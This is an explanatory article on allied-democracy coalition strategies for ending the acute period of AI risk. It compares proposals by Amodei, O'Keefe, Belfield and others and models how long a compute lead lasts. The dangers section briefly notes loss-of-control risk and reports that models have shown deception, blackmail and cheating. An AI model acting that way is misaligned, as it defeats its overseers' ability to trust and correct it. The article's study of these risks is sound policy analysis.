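# Allied coalition strategies for ending the acute period of AI risk

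## The acute risk period and the idea of an exit

A coalition strategy for AI is a plan for a bloc of allied democracies to gain a lead in advanced AI and use it to bring about a stable international order. The best-known version is the "entente strategy", which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put forward in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Supporters hope the lead will end what some writers on AI safety call the acute risk period, the time during which careless, hostile or uncontrolled development of advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The period lasts as long as anyone could cause such a catastrophe.

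### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people and that Nate Soares led at the time. MIRI (2017) set out the idea in a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say much with confidence about what that future looks like, so anyone who rushes to lock one in will probably get it wrong. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to work it out. That period cannot begin while artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across all mental work) might cause an existential catastrophe within decades, because the threat forces people to decide under time pressure. MIRI therefore put ending the acute period first and left the larger questions for later.

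MIRI thought the most likely way to end the acute risk period was some new technology, which early AGI systems would help to develop by carrying out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. The project in charge of those systems would have to keep its secrets, answer to trustworthy leaders and put safety work ahead of almost everything else. It would also need a technological lead, because a developer with rivals close behind has little time for safety measures. Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. A later post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well.

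The coalition strategy still seeks a lead, and for the same reason, but an alliance of states holds it instead of a single project, and the way out of the acute risk period is more a political bargain than an invention. MIRI has meanwhile moved in another direction. Its 2024 strategy update described a turn towards policy in 2023, in the hope that governments might forestall the development of unaligned, smarter-than-human systems (MIRI, 2024).

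### The dangers

Lists of severe AI risks differ slightly. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, surveys nine broad approaches to the problem and considers three risks: takeover by misaligned AI (systems whose goals depart from what their developers intended), wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) gives equal weight to a fourth, mass killing by individuals or small organisations.

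The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report judged that the systems of late 2025 could not yet pose this risk, but models have improved a great deal since. The worry arises because developers do not write a model's behaviour by hand but produce it through an automated training process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation, and concludes that developers are not on track to solve the problem in time. Amodei rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably, or even probably, seek power,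 and thinks abstract arguments have a poor record of predicting what models do. He still takes the danger seriously, because models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, and in a very capable system some fraction of such odd behaviour could be destructive on a large scale. A coalition that accepts Scher and colleagues' view needs a much longer lead than one that accepts Amodei's.

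Mass-casualty misuse requires both ability and motive. Until now the people able to release a plague have mostly been highly trained, with careers and a lot to lose, and very few of them have wanted to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but a contagious agent was beyond its abilities. Amodei fears that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive. By Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He thinks the best objection is that a disturbed person may lack the patience for a process that takes months even with an AI as guide, but he calls this flimsy protection because one sufficiently motivated person would be enough.

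AI that weakens nuclear deterrence could lead to war between great powers. Amodei mentions AI that finds and strikes nuclear submarines, or cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. A state that expects to lose its deterrent next year has a reason to act this year, so a lead in AI can be dangerous before anyone uses it. Scher and colleagues also list the danger of capabilities that make a first strike attractive.

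The fourth danger is AI-enabled dictatorship. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons, together with surveillance that can read and sort a whole population's conversations, would remove much of that check, and a government with a large enough advantage might extend its rule abroad. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about. That ranking calls for some caution because the company he runs stands to gain if Chinese competitors fall behind, though he also names democratic governments and AI companies.

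### What an exit requires

A theory of victory, a term strategists borrow from warfare, is a step-by-step account of how the world gets from the acute risk period to lasting safety. Writers on AI governance had used the term occasionally before Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock argued, in a 2024 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, that people in the field should state their theories of victory openly. In their account, a theory of victory combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame must make existential risk negligible for a very long time and keep humanity's options open, which rules out a safe but permanent tyranny. The strategy must be plausible and guide action, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier does not count.

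They count a risk as "negligible" if the expected time to failure is several hundred or several thousand years. Even a low annual risk can be too high to meet that standard. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the expected time to failure is 100 years, and the chance of getting through a century is about 37 per cent (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). At 0.1 per cent a year, those figures are 1,000 years and about 90 per cent. An expected time of several hundred years therefore requires an annual risk of roughly a third of one per cent or less. They think nuclear deterrence does not meet the standard because it works only as long as the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally.

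The coalition strategy also has a precursor in the nuclear case. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere, except in countries willing to enter a close military alliance with it and share military secrets. An international authority with the sole power to make the bombs would follow. Russell allowed that one or two short wars might be necessary. Albert Einstein called a policy of this kind preventive war and argued that even a victory would leave western Europe in ruins and the Soviet Union to police for generations. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the United States never tried the plan. The analogy is imperfect because, unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI system could escape its maker's control and be copied over a network.

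The acute risk period ends when no actor is both able and tempted to cause the catastrophe. Removing either the ability or the temptation is enough, and which one is practical depends on the actor. For small groups, only limiting ability is likely to help much, since no government can be sure that nobody anywhere wants to kill on a large scale. Reducing temptation may also work with states, because a government that feels secure and shares in the benefits of AI may have little to gain from a dangerous gamble. Temptation here includes being drawn to such gambles without wanting a catastrophe. For example, a developer who cuts safety tests short because a competitor is three weeks behind may cause a catastrophe by accident. The relevant actors also include AI systems that have escaped control and the coalition's own members, who would have more of the ability to cause a catastrophe than anyone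 else.

### What the leaders hold

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Building one from scratch takes data, skilled people and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Scher and colleagues note that sixteen H100s, AI chips from the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Frontier development needs thousands of such chips. Compute also matters after training. Amodei expects the machines that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, so whoever has more compute gets a larger AI workforce and probably a better model.

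Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. Today's models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, so the weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take from a developer. Unlike the theft of a warhead, the theft of weights leaves the original in place.

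Some developers release open-weight models, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines as models whose parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data or the code that produced them. After release, a developer cannot recall the weights, see what users do with the model, or stop them from removing its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model from the American company Meta, for under $200 of compute. The largest models are harder to misuse in this way because running them takes substantial compute and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to lie mostly with well-resourced actors. They also list benefits of open weights, including outside scrutiny, cheaper research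 and a wider spread of power. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped write the framework, so it has a stake in the question.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years ahead of a competitor's needs a ninth of the compute for the same result. The estimate dates from 2024, and later ones are higher. A single invention can save more than a year of this progress. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. Employees can also carry methods out of a company in memory, and only some thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do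 frontier research.

Chips are harder to steal, and no country makes them alone. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential tools and materials. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The United States can therefore refuse to sell China a chip, but it needs help from several other governments to keep China from making an equal one. This is the main practical reason proposals for a lead so often become proposals for an alliance. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and in early 2026 he estimated that China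 was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity.

The models come from far fewer places. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly available models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Chinese developers come next, some months behind, with Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI among the best known. They publish the weights of many of their models, including the best open-weight models in the world. Other democracies have capable developers, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and LG in South Korea, but none of them competes at the frontier. In a coalition, the United States would therefore bring most of the models, and its allies would bring much of what is needed to make the chips.

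A coalition is a middle course between two other ways of ending the acute risk period. In the first, a single state, in practice the United States, wins the lead alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is self-defeating, because the belief that would justify the race, that superintelligence brings decisive military advantage, also makes the race likely to end in war, loss of control or damage to liberal democracy. The second is a universal treaty, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI now favour, under which the United States and China jointly halt the advance towards superintelligence and bring in everyone else. A coalition needs only allies to agree at the start, and negotiates with rivals later, once it has something to bargain with.

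## The coalition argument and its published versions

Between October 2023 and June 2026, several researchers and lawyers, a few former officials and one chief executive published plans for allied states to act together on advanced AI. The plans differ on who belongs, what members share and where the effort ends. Most of them rest on the same chain of reasoning, which their authors rarely write out in full. It has five premises:

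1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it dominant military and economic power.
2. Rivals, in practice China, will build it whatever the democracies do.
3. Democracies acting together can gain a clear lead and hold it.
4. They can turn that lead into terms that other states accept.
5. The coalition can build the technology safely and restrain itself.

### How the premises hold together

The motive for the plan is the expectation that AI will confer dominant power and that China will seek it anyway. If China would stop when asked, a treaty would be cheaper and safer than a contest. The plan needs the claim about terms to offer a way out of the acute risk period, because a lead that never produces a settlement, meaning an agreed order that others accept, only postpones the danger. The claim about restraint addresses the danger from the coalition itself.

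The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent (0.8^5). The premises are not independent, though. Rushing to gain a lead uses up the time for safety work that the lead would provide, and the military superiority that makes an offer hard to refuse also gives a rival a reason to hurry. Other plans for ending the acute risk period also depend on several uncertain steps, so a low probability for this one does not settle which plan is best.

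The case for dominance is largely an argument about labour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and 10 million to weapons research. He thinks a country only three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dubach (2026) observes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts all converge on a single decisive event.

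Amodei was more guarded in 2024. In a footnote to "Machines of Loving Grace", he expected AI to help build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because returns to intelligence diminish and other limits start to matter more. He was writing about science, but if the same limits apply to shipyards and drone factories, a lead in AI matters less than the comparison of marines with swordsmen suggests.

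People assert that rivals will build advanced AI regardless with more confidence than the evidence supports. Amodei points out that American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal, and it did not. That is a reason to distrust the Chinese government's intentions, but it does not show that the government would refuse a treaty that served its own interests. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects more sharply, drawing on the political scientist Nathan Sears, that describing a national race as unavoidable helps to bring it about. Sears argued that humanity failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century because governments framed them as problems of national defence when they were dangers to everyone. If that is right, rivals would build advanced AI partly because of the coalition strategy that this premise is used to justify.

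Supply chains provide the strongest evidence for the claim about a lead. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the total value of the semiconductor supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this supply chain with nuclear trade. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. He adds that the best chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, so a country that loses access soon falls behind. All this assumes that AI progress keeps depending on ever more compute, and Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling failed or algorithms improved enough to end that dependence.

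The usual model for how a coalition with a lead could get others to accept its terms is "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's December 1953 speech offering the world peaceful nuclear technology. O'Keefe, who borrows the name, concedes that some people in poorer countries think the nuclear programmes fell short of their promises. The claim about restraint has the least support. O'Keefe notes that current methods of training an AI to behave rely on people being able to judge its behaviour, which gets harder as the behaviour grows more complicated.

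### Three kinds of coalition

The word "coalition" covers three arrangements that require very different things of a government. A state can agree not to sell certain goods to outsiders, agree to regulate its own AI companies by a common standard, or put money and people into a shared laboratory. Belfield's paper contains a version of each.

Members of a supply-chain club trade freely with one another and withhold AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related services from everyone else (chip denial). They keep their own laws, companies and secrets. The old model is COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War. O'Keefe thinks his own scheme could start out much like COCOM. The modern version began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and other governments joined later.

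Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, starts from a club of this kind and adds a military alliance. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot is benefit sharing, which means giving other states access to AI, chips or the resulting wealth, usually in return for accepting rules. Here the condition is support for the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accept, the holdouts become isolated, until they too are better off giving up the contest. Amodei says that, optimistically, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

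The passage lists no common safety rules. Amodei also hopes democracies will supply information and AI services that autocracies cannot block, including an AI that could coach dissidents with the skill of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A ruling party considering the coalition's offer would have to consider that the coalition also hoped to weaken the party's power at home.

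A regulatory club asks for more, because each member must bind its own developers. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, published in July 2024, is the clearest example. Members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to a common standard aimed at catastrophic risks.
- They would share the benefits, especially with members that would otherwise miss out. Help could take the form of cheap access to models, adaptation to local needs, computing capacity or cash, and the recipients should have the main say in what they get.
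- They would work together to keep high-risk systems out of non-members' hands through export controls and tight security for model weights.

The commitments support one another, because benefits compensate states for the cost of regulation and denial stops outsiders from undercutting the rules. Member states would negotiate standards together, a central organisation would issue them, and national governments would write them into law. Inspections, peer reviews among members and the intelligence services of powerful states would detect violations, and violators could lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe warns that a state might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them, so the help has to be useful to members but stop working if they defect. He also thinks the scheme works best while private companies build frontier AI, since governments may be lenient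 with their own projects.

Belfield splits the same idea between two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A Secure Chips Agreement would forbid members to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He expects the agency to consist of American allies without China. He still thinks the agreement would be less hostile than present policy, because existing controls cut China off, while the agreement would let any state regain access by proving that it follows the rules.

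A joint development project goes furthest. Members build frontier AI together, and the hardest questions are who decides and how to keep secrets from leaking. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, released that year, took about 2 × 10^25, twenty times the limit. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, because they already track the size of the jobs they run. Inside the consortium, researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as systems for finding medicines, which cost almost nothing to copy for every member.

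Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be open to every country, not only democracies. They suggest the United States and China as possible champions and Singapore as an example of a neutral site. They recognize that wide membership conflicts with tight security, and answer that many states could join the ban while few took part in the most sensitive research. They set aside political feasibility, though people who believe a race is unavoidable would challenge them on it. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) place the same institution under a global cap on compute so that it could do its research without being drawn into a race. Scher and colleagues also propose a partnership between Washington and Beijing, but with a halt instead of a shared laboratory.

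Belfield's own joint project is a partnership between the American government, its allies and the large technology companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied governments and Lockheed Martin as lead contractor. Allies in that programme fall into three tiers, which determine how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and when they get aircraft. Estimates put the cost of developing and buying the aircraft at about $400 billion, and the programme is notorious for delays and overruns. Belfield thinks AI could need money on that scale. A frontier training run in 2030 might use 10^29 operations and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

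The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster, train one frontier model and let members use it.
3. If that goes well, they invest in larger clusters, with a new decision every year or two.
4. They fold in the remaining private and national projects. No law would ban outside developers, but chipmakers would sell the best chips to the partnership first and eventually, perhaps, to nobody else.
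5. They reach agreements with adversaries.

China would stay outside because of the risk of espionage. The partnership might instead show it redacted risk assessments, or accept monitoring like that in arms control treaties. Belfield argues that a project with many partners reassures outsiders as a national one cannot, because secretly persuading several governments and companies to join a surprise attack would be hard. The American government would make the final decisions after consulting the others. Allies would still have some leverage, since they could withdraw or, as a distant second best, try to build a rival project from Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian talent, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield doubts that East Asian governments would risk losing American military protection by doing so.

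Aschenbrenner thinks the American government will recognize the stakes around 2027, and that a government-run project will then be inevitable. *Situational Awareness* pairs this project with a coalition of democracies and a regime to stop the technology from spreading.

Belfield ranks company-led, purely national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. The ranks are his own judgements and he does not weight the qualities, so the allied project could still be the wrong choice if feasibility is decisive.

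The three kinds of coalition support different parts of the argument. A supply-chain club can help to win a lead but does nothing to make members' AI safe. A regulatory club addresses safety, though its members' companies may keep racing one another within the rules. A joint project could end that race, but it would concentrate frontier AI in one place. Belfield admits that his would reduce the number of projects from perhaps four to one, and he wants legislatures and courts to oversee it.

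Time may matter as much as design. Belfield says the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI equal to a country of geniuses was likely if existing trends lasted only a year or two more. On that schedule, the supply-chain club, which partly exists, is the only one of the three that could be fully operating before such AI arrives.

### The proposals side by side

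In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei broadened his proposal beyond a supply-chain club. Members would still share chips and equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, defend one another against hostile AI, reject AI-powered repression and cooperate on the economic effects of job losses. Each member would remain sovereign. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards. The paper drops the earlier instruction to scale quickly, and in September 2026 Amodei began to argue for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance.

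| Proposal | What members pool | Lead sought | Offer to outsiders | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | All frontier development, in one secure institution | A monopoly, backed by a worldwide ban | Membership and a share of the benefits; export controls on those that refuse | One global developer, advancing only as it proves safety |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Support for a project run by the American government | A "healthy" lead that leaves time for safety | A non-proliferation regime | Democracies reach superintelligence first and limit its spread |
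| O'Keefe, July 2024 | Safety standards, export controls, benefits | The lead in chips and models that the allies already have | Membership for most states that accept the rules, with aid | Common rules, loosely modelled on the nuclear order |
| Amodei, October 2024 | The chip supply chain and military strength | A clear advantage, "even just a temporary one" | Benefits in return for support; rivals stop competing | An "eternal 1991" |
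| Belfield, September 2024, online July 2025 | Money, chips, talent and energy, in one project | A clear lead over any other project | For rivals, evidence and monitoring but no membership | Most frontier training in the allied project, with arms control around it |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Chips, risk rules, defence, economic policy | Leadership by democracies | Membership for any state that meets the standards | Ideally the whole world inside; otherwise containment of repressive regimes |

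These plans use the coalition's lead for different purposes. Aschenbrenner wants it as a margin for safety, so that developers can slow down at the dangerous moment. Amodei wanted it in 2024 mainly as bargaining power. A coalition cannot use the same months for both. If it starts a year ahead and uses eight months to make its systems safe, it has only a four-month lead when it bargains, and a rival that can see this has a reason to wait. O'Keefe avoids part of this problem by relying on control of chips, which testing a model does not use up. But he expects his scheme to weaken seriously if China builds an independent chip industry, unless China is let in.

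Non-members also face very different bargains. A country with no frontier developers gives up little by joining O'Keefe's club and gains access. China would have to abandon a contest in which it is a few months behind. Most of the proposals are much more specific about countries without frontier developers than about China. Belfield is the exception, since he works out what a rival might receive without joining. But he offers reassurance, and says little about why a great power would settle for that.

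### The missing RAND paper

In a footnote to "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei writes that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, that sets out roughly the plan he describes. The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) also attributed the name to Amodei and RAND in *The Hopium Wars*, which criticises the strategy as a suicide race.

RAND does not appear to have published any paper under that title. Amodei's footnote still called it forthcoming in September 2026, so the footnote is so far the only basis for citing RAND as an authority for the entente. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which reports on exercises built around a scenario of rival AI projects, uses "entente" in nearly the reverse of Amodei's sense, to mean an understanding that some participants would have sought even if it meant giving up America's absolute advantage over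 China. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, describes its plan for avoiding disaster on the way to AGI as "not a strategy for winning the race".

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which appeared in December 2024, two months after Amodei's essay, may be the closest published argument to his. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, wrote it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, then head of RAND. They urge the United States to start working very hard with allies at once to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The subtitle, "Threat Assessment and Coalition Defense", emphasizes protecting members, whereas Amodei's passage is about winning over everyone else.

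### The authors and their interests

Critics have asked who gains from the argument. Tegmark takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI and raises the possibility that the motive is to avoid regulation, as it was when tobacco and oil companies defended their profits, but he does not pursue the charge. Amodei weakens it in his June 2026 essay, where he calls for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release, and says Anthropic will put substantial money behind the proposal. Such rules can still benefit an established company if newcomers find them harder to meet.

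A critic in the magazine Current Affairs objects that Amodei warns of the terrible power these systems give their owners while working to increase that power and supply it to the American military, under a president whom the critic accuses of invading one country and trying to starve another. This challenges the premise that a coalition can restrain itself, because the member with most of the models would also be the hardest to restrain. Amodei's reply, in effect, is his list of domestic safeguards, which includes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and a way for courts or a review panel to switch such weapons off. Those measures would protect a member's own citizens but do little for people in the countries the critic has in mind.

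Among the other authors, O'Keefe discloses that he used to work at OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund based on his view of AI. Belfield had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, but still proposed an American-led project with a clear lead, so the grant did not make him agree with Tegmark.

An author's stake in an argument does not make it wrong, and outsiders can check much of this one, such as the number of firms that make a given machine. The stake matters more where the evidence is the author's own judgement, as when the head of an AI company estimates how soon powerful AI will arrive or how well a developer can control it. The authors are also connected. Amodei thanks both Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on his 2026 essay, and his 2024 version of the argument relied on work done at the organisation Matheny ran. Their agreement is therefore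 weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests.

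## What would count as a decisive lead

The premises about dominant power and about a lead that democracies can hold both depend on what "lead" means. Writers use the word for at least four things: how many months one side's best models are ahead of the other's, how much more compute it has, how fast its companies and government adopt AI, and how much better its armed forces would do in a war. A country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another.

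A decisive lead is an advantage in AI that is large enough and lasts long enough to change what rivals can achieve by competing or fighting. A temporary lead may not do this, because a rival that expects to catch up in six months can often wait. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year even though only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives one of the most specific public accounts of the lead that democracies might win. It describes competition on four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution (whose chips and models the world economy runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable through the transition). It ranks intelligence first but accepts that a country could make up for a weaker model by putting it to use faster. It also objects to calling the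 contest a race, because that suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability that appears in 2028 does not reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing makes up the difference with rapid adoption at home and cheap exports.

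### How many months an advantage in chips buys

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and both know the same algorithms. Suppose also that effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for improvements in methods, grows by a factor of g every year on both sides. The follower reaches the leader's present position once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. That takes t years, where g^t = R, so:

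lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, that lead would be worth ln 11 / ln 4 = 1.73 years, or about 21 months. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency also improves about sixfold a year. Together, these give 24-fold growth a year, which shortens the lead to about 9 months.

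The chips are the same in both cases, so the follower has to grow elevenfold either way, but it gets there sooner when everything is improving faster. With growth of 24 times a year, each doubling of the compute ratio adds only about 2.6 months to the lead.

Neither input is known precisely. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. They also report that 72 per cent of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7, although Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the ratio at about 10 and the resulting lead at about 8 months, which by the formula implies growth by a factor of about 32 a year. IFP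 thinks much tighter controls could raise the ratio to well over 100.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead with a ratio of 7 | Lead with a ratio of 11 | Lead with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (chips only, illustrative) | 17 months | 21 months | 40 months |
| 15 times (chips 2.5, algorithms 6) | 9 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| 24 times (chips 4, algorithms 6) | 7 months | 9 months | 17 months |
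| 32 times (implied by IFP's figures) | 7 months | 8 months | 16 months |

A ratio of 11 gives a 12-month lead only if effective compute grows no faster than 11 times a year, and a 24-month lead only if it grows no faster than about 3.3 times. Recent growth estimates are higher than both rates. IFP thinks the efficiency of training compute alone may be rising at least tenfold a year. A chip ratio of 11 would therefore fall short of Anthropic's range. IFP quotes an industry estimate that ending distillation would add about 7 months, bringing the total to between 15 and 18 months. Reaching the top of Anthropic's range would also require a ratio nearer 100. IFP's best case is a little over two years, and it depends on several policies working at once.

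The ratio also compares countries, but companies train the models. If three American developers split the American compute equally and China put all its chips behind one project, each American company would have less than four times as much compute as its Chinese competitor. At 24-fold annual growth, a fourfold advantage is a lead of about 5 months. This is an argument for Belfield's joint project, although China's compute is also divided among several companies.

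The logarithm in the formula applies only to how soon the follower can train an equally good model. The number of copies a country can run is proportional to its chips. If China obtained the best American model tomorrow, by theft or by its own efforts, the United States could still run about 11 copies for every Chinese one. In terms of Amodei's "country of geniuses", that would be 100 million geniuses against 9 million. This advantage does not run out after 9 months, and it may be a better basis for a durable lead than the gap between models. Whether it would be decisive depends on whether 9 million are enough to defend a country against 100 million, and nobody has a good way to answer that.

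### When AI does the research

The formula also assumes that both sides know the same algorithms. AI that speeds up AI research could break that assumption, because the developer with the better model can use it to find better algorithms, which improve the next model. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms, since a developer with more chips can run more experiments.

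In the case where the ratio of effective compute is 11 and growth is 24 times a year, suppose the leader's AI systems double the speed of its research on algorithms. The leader then makes a 36-fold gain from algorithms each year instead of a sixfold one, while the follower carries on as before. After a year the ratio has risen to 66, and the follower is 16 months behind instead of 9. If the leader's methods leak, it loses the extra seven months.

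If the follower's AI systems speed up its research by the same amount, the gap shrinks to about 6 months, because both sides now grow 144-fold a year. But those 6 months contain as much progress as the 9 months before. It is hard to judge the size of a lead from its length in months without knowing the pace of progress.

Some methods may also help the leader more even when both sides know them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. He is discussing whether AI research could accelerate sharply without more chips, and thinks the effect makes little difference to that question. In a contest between unequal developers, though, the follower would gain less from the same idea, so the true lead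 would be somewhat longer than the formula suggests.

The evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by the company's own models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to such work are rising fast and getting harder to measure. But AI can do more of the work without speeding up progress. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests showed a steeper trend once its Mythos models arrived, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

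Outsiders can do little to determine whether a lead is decisive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A rival government trying to judge how fast an American lead was growing would know less than METR did.

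People disagree, even within Anthropic, about how much of the lead comes from chips. In May the company wrote that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is only about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, so a country with a tenth of the American compute could still train models on that scale. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which partly reconciles the two statements, because the experiments that lead to better algorithms also run on chips. But if he is right,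 the lead depends more on methods, which people can take elsewhere, than the case for chip denial implies.

### How far ahead the United States is

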